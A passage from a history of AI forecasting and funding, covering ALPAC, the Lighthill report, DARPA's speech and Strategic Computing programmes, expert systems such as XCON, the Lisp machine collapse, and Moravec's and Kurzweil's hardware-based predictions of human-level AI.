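| Outside contractors | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service (human translators) | $16 |

The last figure is based on English words and the others on Russian words. English versions usually run longer, so the real gap was somewhat smaller, but the cheapest human service still cost far less than the machine and produced better text. The machine was also slow. According to Hutchins, the Air Force's documents took 109 days to go through its system, mostly because of correcting and printing, while outside contractors took at least 65.

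The committee found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It printed recent machine output next to sentences from the 1954 Georgetown demonstration and pointed out that the older sentences were easier to read. Hutchins is right that the comparison is unfair, since the newer systems had to cope with unprepared scientific text, but it also shows how wrong anyone was to take the 1954 sentences as a sample of what was coming.

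ALPAC put government spending over ten years at "some $20 million", a figure that many later writers have repeated as the cost of the failure. Hutchins went through the committee's accounts and found that the total included $59,000 for ALPAC itself, more than $1.3 million for linguistic research that had little to do with translation, and large Air Force grants that partly paid for computer equipment. He thinks the United States actually spent closer to $12 million to $13 million on translation research.

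The committee also gets too much credit, or blame, for ending the work. Nelson (1967) wrote in a news report for *Science* that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic and reducing funds for four or five years. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had closed in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. A few others continued after the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975. ALPAC did, however, make the decline very hard to reverse. Hutchins writes that substantial American funding disappeared for some twenty years and that interest in the subject became "almost shameful".

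R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson that exaggerated claims had turned many people against machine translation. In the same interview he predicted that "freely usable machine translation" would arrive within four to five years, perhaps sooner. If he meant accurate translation of general text without human correction, he was wrong by decades. But 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were regularly using uncorrected output because they could get it faster than a human translation, so by a looser standard some machine translation was already usable.

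ALPAC still recommended supporting linguistics "as science", and Pierce wanted the NSF to spend $2.5–3 million a year on using computers in linguistics.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent connection to a military function. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to a 1973 law. These were probably different measures, since the 1969 rule covered the whole department and Congress soon relaxed it. ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972, becoming DARPA.

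Haigh attributes the restriction to a common fear during the Vietnam War that the military was gaining too much power over university research. Congress was not responding to Simon's or Minsky's predictions, and the rule applied to laboratories whether or not they had made any. The effects were gradual. MIT's December 1970 proposal still listed no military use among its objectives. Over the following years, DARPA asked for more direct military justification and attached more conditions to its grants, while the NSF took on more responsibility for basic research.

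### The Lighthill report and McCarthy's reply

Failed forecasts had a more direct influence in Britain. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion of AI. He spent two months on his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, and finished it in July 1972. The council published it the next year with replies from four other scientists, in a volume known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

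Lighthill approved of research on automating particular tasks and of using computers to study the brain. He objected to the work meant to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots" and which included most attempts at general intelligence. He singled out one general cause of its disappointing results, "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion".

In chess the explosion comes from the number of possible moves, but Lighthill was thinking of a machine that organises a large store of knowledge for itself. If it has n facts and must consider every possible group of them, there are

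2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ

groups, since each fact is either in a group or out of it. Ten facts give 1,024 groups, twenty give about a million, and forty give about a trillion. Doubling the computer's speed allows it to handle only one more fact in the same time. Lighthill concluded that faster machines would not rescue general methods. Programs succeeded only when their authors supplied detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject, as in DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. The best chess programs played like an English county club player, and Lighthill credited even that mostly to the people who had written the rules for judging a position. A general-purpose problem solver, he wrote, seemed "as remote as ever".

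Lighthill also used the forecasts as evidence. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out before believing these, and he referred to the "lamentable failure" of the inflated ones. He listed dozens of people he had consulted, including McCarthy, Michie and Minsky, but did not say which of them had made the predictions about the 1980s and 2000.

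John McCarthy answered Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974). He argued that Lighthill had no category for the field's main scientific work, the study of how problems can be solved, whether by a brain or a machine. He also wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by definition a way of reducing it. Newell and Simon's work of the 1950s shows that McCarthy was right about this. Nor does the explosion rule out a program that learns for itself which combinations are worth examining. But nobody in 1974 had such a program for problems of any breadth, so McCarthy had rebutted the general argument without showing that Lighthill had misjudged the results.

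McCarthy largely conceded the point about forecasts. He wrote that the inventors of some general schemes for intelligence, including Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, had published predictions of what computers would do by certain times, and that "regrettably they were mistaken". He added that it would be "a great relief" to everyone else in AI if such people stated their hopes more cautiously. He also mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet of his own if chess programs had not improved enough by 1978. His opponent, the Scottish chess master David Levy, collected after beating the strongest program of the day in a match that year. McCarthy is one of the few forecasters in this history who paid a fixed sum for being wrong.

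Lighthill also predicted that AI would break up over the next 25 years, with its useful parts joining engineering, psychology and neurobiology. Much of the research did become more specialised, but AI still existed as a field in 1997. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques.

Lighthill's independence is open to question. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost and says, citing Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), that Lighthill received "quite a strong steer" about the expected findings. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's leading centre for AI. Members of Michie's department were quarrelling,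 and Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. If Haigh is right, the council already wanted to withdraw the money, and the failed forecasts gave it a good argument for doing so.

The introduction to an online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Groups at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex continued their research on a smaller scale until a new government programme revived the field in 1983, although some histories claim that the report ended British AI research.

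### Did the speech programme fail?

In 1971 ARPA began a five-year programme to build computers that could understand spoken sentences. According to one common account, the agency expected a system that would obey a pilot's voice commands, received one that understood words only in certain orders, felt cheated and cancelled the contract in 1974. Others count the programme as a success. The results can be checked against goals that a planning group chaired by Allen Newell wrote down in advance. Harpy, a system from Newell's own university, Carnegie Mellon, came closest to meeting them.

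| Goal set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Continuous speech from many cooperative speakers | Five speakers |
| A quiet room and a good microphone | A computer terminal room and a close-talking microphone |
| Slight adjustment for each speaker | 20 to 30 practice sentences each |
| A vocabulary of 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| An artificial grammar and a restricted task | Requests to search a collection of documents |
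| Fewer than 10% of sentences misunderstood | 5% |
| About 300 million computer instructions per second of speech | About 28 million |

Harpy met nearly all of these goals, some comfortably. Only the goal of "many" speakers is open to dispute, since Harpy handled five. Its designers had stored every permitted sentence in one large network of sounds. As a person spoke, the program followed the paths that best matched the speech and dropped the rest. It therefore couldn't recognize a sentence outside its grammar, but the 1971 goals explicitly allowed an artificial grammar.

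The other teams did worse. A second Carnegie Mellon system, Hearsay-II, misunderstood about 9% of sentences on a similar task. Bolt, Beranek and Newman's system misunderstood 56% and System Development Corporation's 76%, though both used harder grammars. The teams demonstrated their systems in 1976, when the five years were up, and DARPA then declined to pay for a second five-year programme. These dates also don't fit the story of a cancellation in 1974.

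The two accounts are easier to reconcile if DARPA's officials wanted more than the document specified. Even Harpy took about 80 seconds to process one second of speech on Carnegie Mellon's computer. The goals were written for a computer some 300 times faster, and no pilot could have used the system until one was available. The researchers could answer a charge of failure by pointing to the written goals, but DARPA was still free to decide that it didn't want what they had built.

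### Moravec's account of rising promises

Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, gave the best-known explanation of the American cuts. He recalled in Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI that researchers' first promises to DARPA had been much too optimistic and that their results fell well short. They felt they couldn't promise less when they next applied for money, so they promised more. Moravec also recalled hearing that some at DARPA wanted to teach certain researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of two million dollars a year "to almost nothing".

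The incentive Moravec described is easy to understand, because a laboratory that lowers its promises admits that its last ones were wrong just when it needs its funding renewed. Patrick Winston, who was at MIT, not Stanford, made a remark in 1982 that supports Moravec's account, about being "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". But the two men used such similar words that they may have been repeating a story circulating in the field.

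Better evidence comes from machine translation. In 1954 Leon Dostert of Georgetown expected useful results in three to five years. Thirteen years later Macdonald, who by then ran Georgetown's project, expected them in four to five more years. Although he was speaking to a reporter, not applying for a grant, he did what Moravec described, acknowledging the old exaggerations without promising any less.

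MIT's proposal is evidence against Moravec's account, because it contains frank warnings and gives no date for human-level AI. But one proposal cannot show whether promises rose or fell from year to year. To test the account properly, a historian would need to compare a series of proposals from the same laboratory with what it delivered. Until someone does, Moravec's story is a believable description of the mood at some laboratories, but weak evidence about what they wrote to DARPA.

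### Haigh's objection

Haigh argues that AI did not go through a general winter, a period of reduced funding and interest, from about 1974 to 1980, though many histories call those years the first AI winter. He looked up the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. From 1973 to 1978, which should have included the worst of the winter, it grew by about 23% a year. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

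These figures measure interest rather than funding, since joining SIGART cost little and a member might have been a student or a programmer with no research grant. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote that the hope of useful applications kept overall funding steady through the 1970s and that a boom began in about 1975. Nilsson, who worked in the field throughout, gives a general impression without yearly totals, but it is consistent with Haigh's numbers.

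Haigh argues that the popular story arose because DARPA's stricter terms hurt a few famous laboratories most, and their members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. This seems right for the United States but fits Britain much less well. For American translation researchers, the winter was real and lasted far longer than six years.

### Who lost and who did not

| Who | What they lost | What they kept or later won |
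|---|---|---|
| Georgetown's translation group | Its funding after 1963 | Its systems stayed in use at Oak Ridge and at a European nuclear laboratory |
| Other American translation researchers | Most government support for about twenty years | A few projects lasted into the 1970s |
| Michie's laboratory and other British groups | Much of their support for almost a decade | Smaller research groups |
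| Carnegie Mellon's speech team | A second five-year programme | A system that met nearly all its written goals |
| Minsky and McCarthy | ARPA's easy terms | Turing Awards in 1969 and 1971 |
| Newell and Simon | ARPA's easy terms | A joint Turing Award in 1975, and a Nobel prize for Simon in 1978 |

Georgetown is the clearest case of a group that overpromised and then lost its funding. Elsewhere, the cuts depended more on the sponsor's needs than on how accurate anyone's predictions had been. Translation researchers who had made no rash predictions lost their grants along with those who had, and Harpy's makers lost their funding even though they had delivered what they promised.

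The ACM gave Minsky the Turing Award for his central role in "creating, shaping, promoting, and advancing" AI. It honoured Newell and Simon for basic contributions to AI, the psychology of human thought and list processing, a way of storing data that lets a program rearrange it as it runs. Simon won his Nobel prize for "pioneering research into the decision-making process within economic organizations", which he began in the 1940s. He had shown that managers cannot compare every option and usually settle for one that is good enough.

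Forecasters did become more careful. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. AI also lost some standing within computer science, where, as Haigh points out, the mathematical theory of computation became more prestigious. After Newell and Simon, no AI researcher received the Turing Award until 1994, when one of the two winners was Raj Reddy, who had led the speech research at Carnegie Mellon.

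## Expert systems and the national programmes of the 1980s

During the 1970s some AI researchers gave up on general problem solvers and turned to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task. The leading promoter of expert systems was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Herbert Simon. He had helped build DENDRAL, the chemistry program that even Lighthill counted as a success, and he thought a program's knowledge of its subject mattered more than its general methods of reasoning. Because companies could use such programs straight away, private investors put money into AI on a large scale for the first time, and they stood to lose it if the forecasts were wrong.

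### How XCON configured an order

The best-known commercial expert system was R1, later renamed XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the late 1970s for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers chose from a huge range of components, and some orders lacked an essential part or included incompatible parts. Technical editors corrected each order and wrote instructions for assembling the computer, but they could not keep up. Digital had tried to automate the job with conventional programs and failed.

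McDermott wrote the editors' knowledge as if-then rules. One of them, in simplified form, was:

> IF the current task is connecting disk drives to data channels,
> and one drive has no channel yet,
> and a channel that already serves a drive has room for another,
> and the cable the drive needs is known,
> THEN assign the drive to that channel.

XCON kept a list of facts about the order. At each step it looked for a rule whose conditions matched those facts, carried out the rule and added the result to the list, which might then trigger another rule. Once a drive had a channel, for example, another rule could add the cable. Programmers call this forward chaining. XCON rarely had to try alternatives, because its rules usually left one sensible next step, so it largely avoided the combinatorial explosion as long as people kept supplying the right rules.

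Writing and maintaining an expert system's rules took a lot of work. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside Digital, says that XCON arrived from the university in 1980 with about 750 rules. The engineers who took it over, most of them new to AI, needed about a year and a lot of help before they could maintain it. By about 1984, when Polit was writing, it had 2,500 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) put the total at 6,200, with about half changing every year, or roughly 60 a week. To get enough people for this work, Digital set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

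Estimates of how much money XCON saved vary. Muehlhauser quotes a standard AI textbook's estimate of $40 million a year by 1986, and course notes from the University of Auckland attribute the same annual figure to Digital. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* and Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* both give $25 million a year. Some histories instead give $40 million over six years, which is probably a garbled version of the annual figure, since it would mean less than $7 million a year, far below either annual estimate. The first publication of the $40 million figure is hard to trace, and it is unclear whether any of the estimates subtract XCON's building and maintenance costs, which the Auckland notes put at "many millions of dollars". One can say with confidence only that XCON probably saved Digital tens of millions of dollars a year before costs.

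### A boom in narrow products

Other companies wanted the same results. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, by which time the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development. DuPont's systems saved it an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each. These systems were useful, but XCON's results were a poor guide to what a typical buyer could expect.

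Muehlhauser concludes that this boom was mainly about narrow commercial products, not human-level AI. The collection of published forecasts he examined includes only three predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. Hans Moravec made two of them and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third, and both men extrapolated from the growth of computing power, not from the success of expert systems. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser treats this opening as a hook for readers, because the rest of the article described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work.

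His conclusion fits the companies well but the government programmes less well, because their sponsors talked about machines that would see, speak and reason.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the Western response

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project at a conference in Tokyo. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey (2018) puts the project's budget at $500 million over ten years. The planners wanted a new kind of computer, with many processors drawing logical inferences at once, and AI software that people could use in ordinary Japanese. Garvey stresses that the project was basic research, with no plan to make commercial products.

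Feigenbaum had advised the planners, and he praised the project in an invited speech at the conference. As soon as he got home, he began travelling to American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In 1983 he and Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan was trying to become "the dominant industrial power in the world" and that the United States needed a large project of its own. Feigenbaum may have been sincerely alarmed, but he had also co-founded two expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which later won contracts under the American programme.

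The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out in a review that 25 years earlier, American AI leaders had described nearly identical goals as almost within reach. Congress paid more attention to Feigenbaum, who testified that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable".

DARPA was by then preparing its own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, report that Robert Cooper, the agency's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still used a forecast of Japanese success, which he did not believe, to raise money for the programme. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted. It worked so well that a senior congressional aide urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for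 the first year.

Britain also reacted to Japan. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national programme in 1982, before Strategic Computing existed, and the Alvey programme began the next year with about £350 million from government and industry. It covered chips, software, user interfaces and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and it restored much of the support that British AI had lost after the Lighthill report. The European Community and a group of American companies also set up large research programmes, each partly to keep up with the others.

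### Ten-year goals and what came of them

Strategic Computing had the most specific goals, largely because Cooper thought Congress would not fund it without them. He insisted on named applications and dates. Kahn wanted instead to improve chips, computer designs and AI software, and let military uses emerge from the results. He compared demanding exact results to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find.

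While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist new to the agency, rewrite the plan. Kahn then agreed to supply the timetables, which he collected from experts around the country, but only if the document was "nameless". According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn was too embarrassed to claim authorship and too jealous to credit Conway. As a result, some of the most detailed AI forecasts of the decade had no named author.

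One of the applications was a robot scout vehicle that would cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. The planners estimated that it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, processing 7,000 rules a second. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and processed 50 to 100 a second, so the new system would have to be at least 70 times faster. The computer running it would also have to fit into 15 cubic feet.

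| Programme | Main goals | Delivered | Not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992, about $500 million | Parallel computers for logical inference, and AI software that people could use in ordinary Japanese | Working parallel computers and a programming language for them | Machines with broad reasoning ability |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993, about $1 billion | A scout vehicle, a pilot's assistant, a naval battle planner and "a broad base of machine intelligence technology" | Faster parallel computers, and a vehicle that drove itself, mostly on roads | The 60 km/h cross-country scout, and machine intelligence in general |
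| Alvey, from 1983, about £350 million | Stronger British research in chips, software and knowledge-based systems | Joint projects between universities and companies, and a revival of AI research | A full second phase, which the government declined to fund |

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised", though they credit it with some remarkable technical successes. DARPA's managers dropped the weaker parts, kept the stronger ones and carried on under the name "high performance computing".

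DARPA's most celebrated AI product from these years was DART, a program that helped to plan military transport during the 1991 Gulf War. It is often said to have saved as much money by 1995 as the agency had spent on AI in thirty years, though this may be exaggerated. DART was not one of the three applications in the 1983 plan, which supports Kahn's view that nobody could say in advance which uses would succeed.

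Garvey complains that American computer scientists called the Fifth Generation a failure but did not hold Western programmes to the same standard. Roland and Shiman's verdict on Strategic Computing is an exception, but it came years after the money had been spent. At a conference in 1985, one participant said that the programme was "already a success. We've got the money."

### Warnings from inside the field

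Several insiders voiced concern while the money was still coming in. Patrick Winston told *Fortune* in 1982 that the field had exaggerated in the past, and that he feared the new fad would create "romantic expectations that, unfulfilled, will lead to great disappointment, as happened before".

Two years later the main American AI society held a panel on the subject at its annual meeting. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse when its vehicles failed to move, the Fifth Generation and every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people were already calling this the "AI winter". He did not think this worst case was very likely, but he wanted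 the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled a colleague telling him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." Few researchers have admitted so plainly to missing their own deadline. Schank now worried that large companies were setting up AI groups with staff who had little training in the subject. He expected those groups to disappoint and the companies' presidents to complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, who would then cut research funding.

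John McDermott, XCON's designer, doubted this. He thought disappointed customers would learn what the technology could do and keep using it. But when an audience member asked for successful systems other than his own, he named a few and admitted he did not know how much their owners used them.

Ronald Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among companies making AI machines and expert systems, and it began within three years. He also expected government funding to hold steady and probably grow. He was wrong about his own agency, where Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, cut AI research severely. Drew McDermott's worst case came only partly true. Many start-ups failed, but not all, and the Fifth Generation project ran for its full ten years.

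Later accounts often credit the warning to Schank and Minsky, but Minsky was not on the panel. *Fortune* had quoted both men that year saying that expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques.

In December 1984, two members of a Defense Department advisory panel dissented from its generally favourable report on Strategic Computing. One was Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers. He wrote that the plan stressed "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". He recommended concentrating on powerful small computers, which commercial competition was already improving. By then the programme was well under way, and Roland and Shiman say the two men had little power to change it.

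### Why the Lisp machine market collapsed

The small computers that Brooks favoured soon ruined part of the AI industry. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, which John McCarthy had invented in the late 1950s. A Lisp program constantly creates and discards lists of symbols, and it has to check each item's data type as it runs. Ordinary processors of the early 1980s needed extra instructions for every check, while Lisp machines had circuits that made the check during the calculation. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which both grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, specialised in these machines, and Xerox and Texas Instruments sold them too.

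This advantage could last only if Lisp machines improved as fast as other computers. Suppose that a Lisp machine starts out four times as fast as an ordinary workstation, that its makers double its speed every three years, and that the workstation's speed doubles every eighteen months. After t years the Lisp machine's lead is

4 × 2^(t/3) ÷ 2^(t/1.5) = 4 × 2^(−t/3)

The lead falls to 2 after three years and to 1 after six. If the workstation costs half as much, it is equally good value after three years. These figures are invented, but workstations did improve faster, because their makers sold to engineers, banks and universities as well as AI laboratories and could spread the cost of designing each new chip over many more machines.

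In 1987 demand for Lisp machines collapsed. Customers could instead run Lisp on workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems, using software from Lucid and other suppliers. By a common estimate, a business worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year.

Ordinary competition probably explains most of that loss. Customers who had lost faith in AI would have had no use for Lisp on a Sun workstation either. Makers of dedicated word processors also lost their market to general-purpose personal computers in that decade, though they had made no promises about AI. The Lisp machine companies misjudged the computer market by predicting that AI programs would go on needing special hardware.

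Disappointed expectations hurt the software companies more than competition from workstations, which does not explain their troubles because programs could move to the new computers, and many did. Lucid itself still failed in the 1990s, and many customers abandoned their expert systems, which could make absurd mistakes on unusual cases, did not learn, and needed constant attention from trained staff. Buyers could have found out about the running costs, since Polit had written before the collapse that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DARPA's cuts also reduced demand for both hardware and software. Nobody can measure each cause's share without sales records that separate them.

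### What became of the companies and the promoters

Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993, so their shareholders and employees bore much of the loss. Xerox and Texas Instruments left the business and survived because they had other products to sell. Some expert-system companies found buyers. Neuron Data ended up owned by Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*. Banks and insurers still use rule-based programs for routine decisions, usually without calling them AI.

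Most of the officials had moved on before anyone could judge their goals. Cooper and Kahn both left DARPA in 1985, eight years before the end of the programme they had persuaded Congress to fund. The agency had seven directors during the programme's ten years, counting one acting director. Kahn founded a non-profit research organisation and shared the 2004 Turing Award for his earlier work on the design of the internet. Conway became a professor and associate dean at the University of Michigan. In Japan, Kazuhiro Fuchi, who had directed the Fifth Generation's research centre, became a professor at the University of Tokyo.

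Admitting his missed forecast evidently did not ruin Schank, who moved to Northwestern University in 1989 to run a new institute with corporate backing. The collapse did not hurt Feigenbaum either. In 1994 he shared the Turing Award with Raj Reddy, for work that included showing the commercial potential of AI, and became chief scientist of the US Air Force.

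## Forecasts from computing power, and the first studies of the record, 1988 to 2016

In 1988, a year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, which used the price of computers to predict when AI would reach human level. Moravec had seen researchers' promises grow at Stanford in the 1970s and was now building robots at Carnegie Mellon. In the 1990s the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method and brought it to a far larger public. Unlike Minsky's "I am convinced", their forecasts rested on arithmetic that anyone could check.

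### From the retina to a date

The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then projects the past fall in computing prices forward to find the year when that much power becomes affordable.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robots already had programs that did a similar job. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, one for each small patch of the image, to mark an edge or a movement there. It renews them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

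1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Moravec concluded that it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, to match it.

In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gives the example of a laptop that cost $1,600 and ran at 500 MIPS, or about 310 MIPS per $1,000. Matching the brain would take some 320,000 times as much, which is 18.3 doublings. Moravec reported that computing power per dollar had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s.

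| If power per dollar doubles every | Years needed | A brain's worth for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 | 2017 |
| 18 months | 27 | 2026 |
| 24 months | 37 | 2036 |

Moravec's own answer was the 2020s. He said this assumed "the present rate", but yearly doubling gives an earlier date, so he seems to have allowed for a slowdown without saying so.

The date depends much less on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain needs ten times more power than Moravec thought, computers need only 3.3 more doublings, which take five years at the 18-month rate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he raised his estimate from one trillion operations per second in 1974 to ten trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. The last increase came from comparing the brain and the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons.

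He offered Deep Blue's chess match against Kasparov as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The machine's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and if his estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

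Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. The result was 20 quadrillion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $4,000 computer to reach that speed by 2019.

### The dates so far

Moravec's earliest dates for human-equivalent machines were conditional. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could connect a million new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. A few years later, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still wrote of achieving human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s he realised nobody would pay for an Apollo project in AI, and allowed about 20 years for a supercomputer to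 reach human equivalence. In *Mind Children* he moved the date for a cheap machine to 2030.

Others reached similar dates. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that "within thirty years" people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He relied largely on the trend in hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared brains with computers, and argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

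| Forecast | Date | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: ten trillion operations per second in a $1,000 computer | 2030 | Came true early, in the late 2010s |
| Moravec, 1998: 100 trillion for $1,000 | 2020s | Roughly true by 2025 |
| Moravec, 1999: robots as big as people that do almost any simple chore | 2010 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1999: a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities | 2040 | Not yet due |
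| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the latest | Missed the first date; the second is not yet due |
| Bostrom, 1998: superhuman AI | About 2033 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 20 quadrillion calculations per second for $4,000 | 2019 | Failed |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the "Singularity", when machine intelligence transforms human life | 2045 | Not yet due |

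Moravec's hardware forecasts have been remarkably accurate. In January 2025 the chip company Nvidia launched a graphics processor that could do about 100 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second. Its list price was $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars, though buyers also needed a computer to put it in.

A computer passes the Turing test if judges who question it in writing cannot tell it from a person. People already often mistake chatbots for humans in short conversations, but Kurzweil's $20,000 bet on the test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has stricter rules that require hours of questioning. The bet runs to the end of 2029 and, like McCarthy's bet on computer chess, will cost the loser money.

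### Why enough power was not enough

A forecast of when hardware will be powerful enough can date human-level AI only if the software is ready at about the same time. Moravec argued that it would be. He pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about 1 MIPS, because researchers used advances in hardware to get cheaper machines instead of faster ones. When their computers sped up in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. He concluded that AI had failed for thirty years mainly because the computers were too slow.

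John McCarthy, Moravec's former adviser, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough, and joked that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec was closer to the truth about hardware, since today's AI systems need vastly more computing power than any machine of the 1970s could supply. Moravec also foresaw in 1998 that large central computers would learn from huge sets of examples, and that makers would copy the results into many smaller machines.

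But Moravec's own figures are evidence against his timing. By 2004 several supercomputers exceeded the ten trillion operations per second that he had thought sufficient in 1988, and by 2008 the fastest had reached ten times his later estimate, yet no human-level AI followed. He had already offered an explanation, which was that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available. But companies spent billions of dollars on computers for AI in the 2020s, so he was wrong about what they would pay. Even then, they needed new training methods as well as more chips.

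The economist Robin Hanson raised another difficulty in a debate published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). If progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer, he asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest? Moravec's graph of falling prices could not show how much progress concentrating computing power in this way would bring, although the date of human-level AI might depend on it.

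*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) made the general objection to forecasts from computing power. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They distinguished "grind", steady work that planners can schedule, from "insight", which planners can't schedule. A forecast from computing power treats AI as grind, and they complained that forecasters often gave no argument that AI could be built without new insight.

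To his credit, Moravec said in 1999 that he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some skills after their computers had enough power for a whole brain. He also predicted that, at intermediate stages, a robot with 5,000 MIPS would have the mind of a lizard and do simple chores, and one with a mouse's 100,000 MIPS would learn from reward and punishment. Home computers with good graphics processors passed the mouse's figure in the 2000s, but the trainable household robots did not follow. His scale was therefore a poor guide to when robots would acquire particular skills, though this doesn't prove that brains have an ability computers lack.

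### Grading Kurzweil

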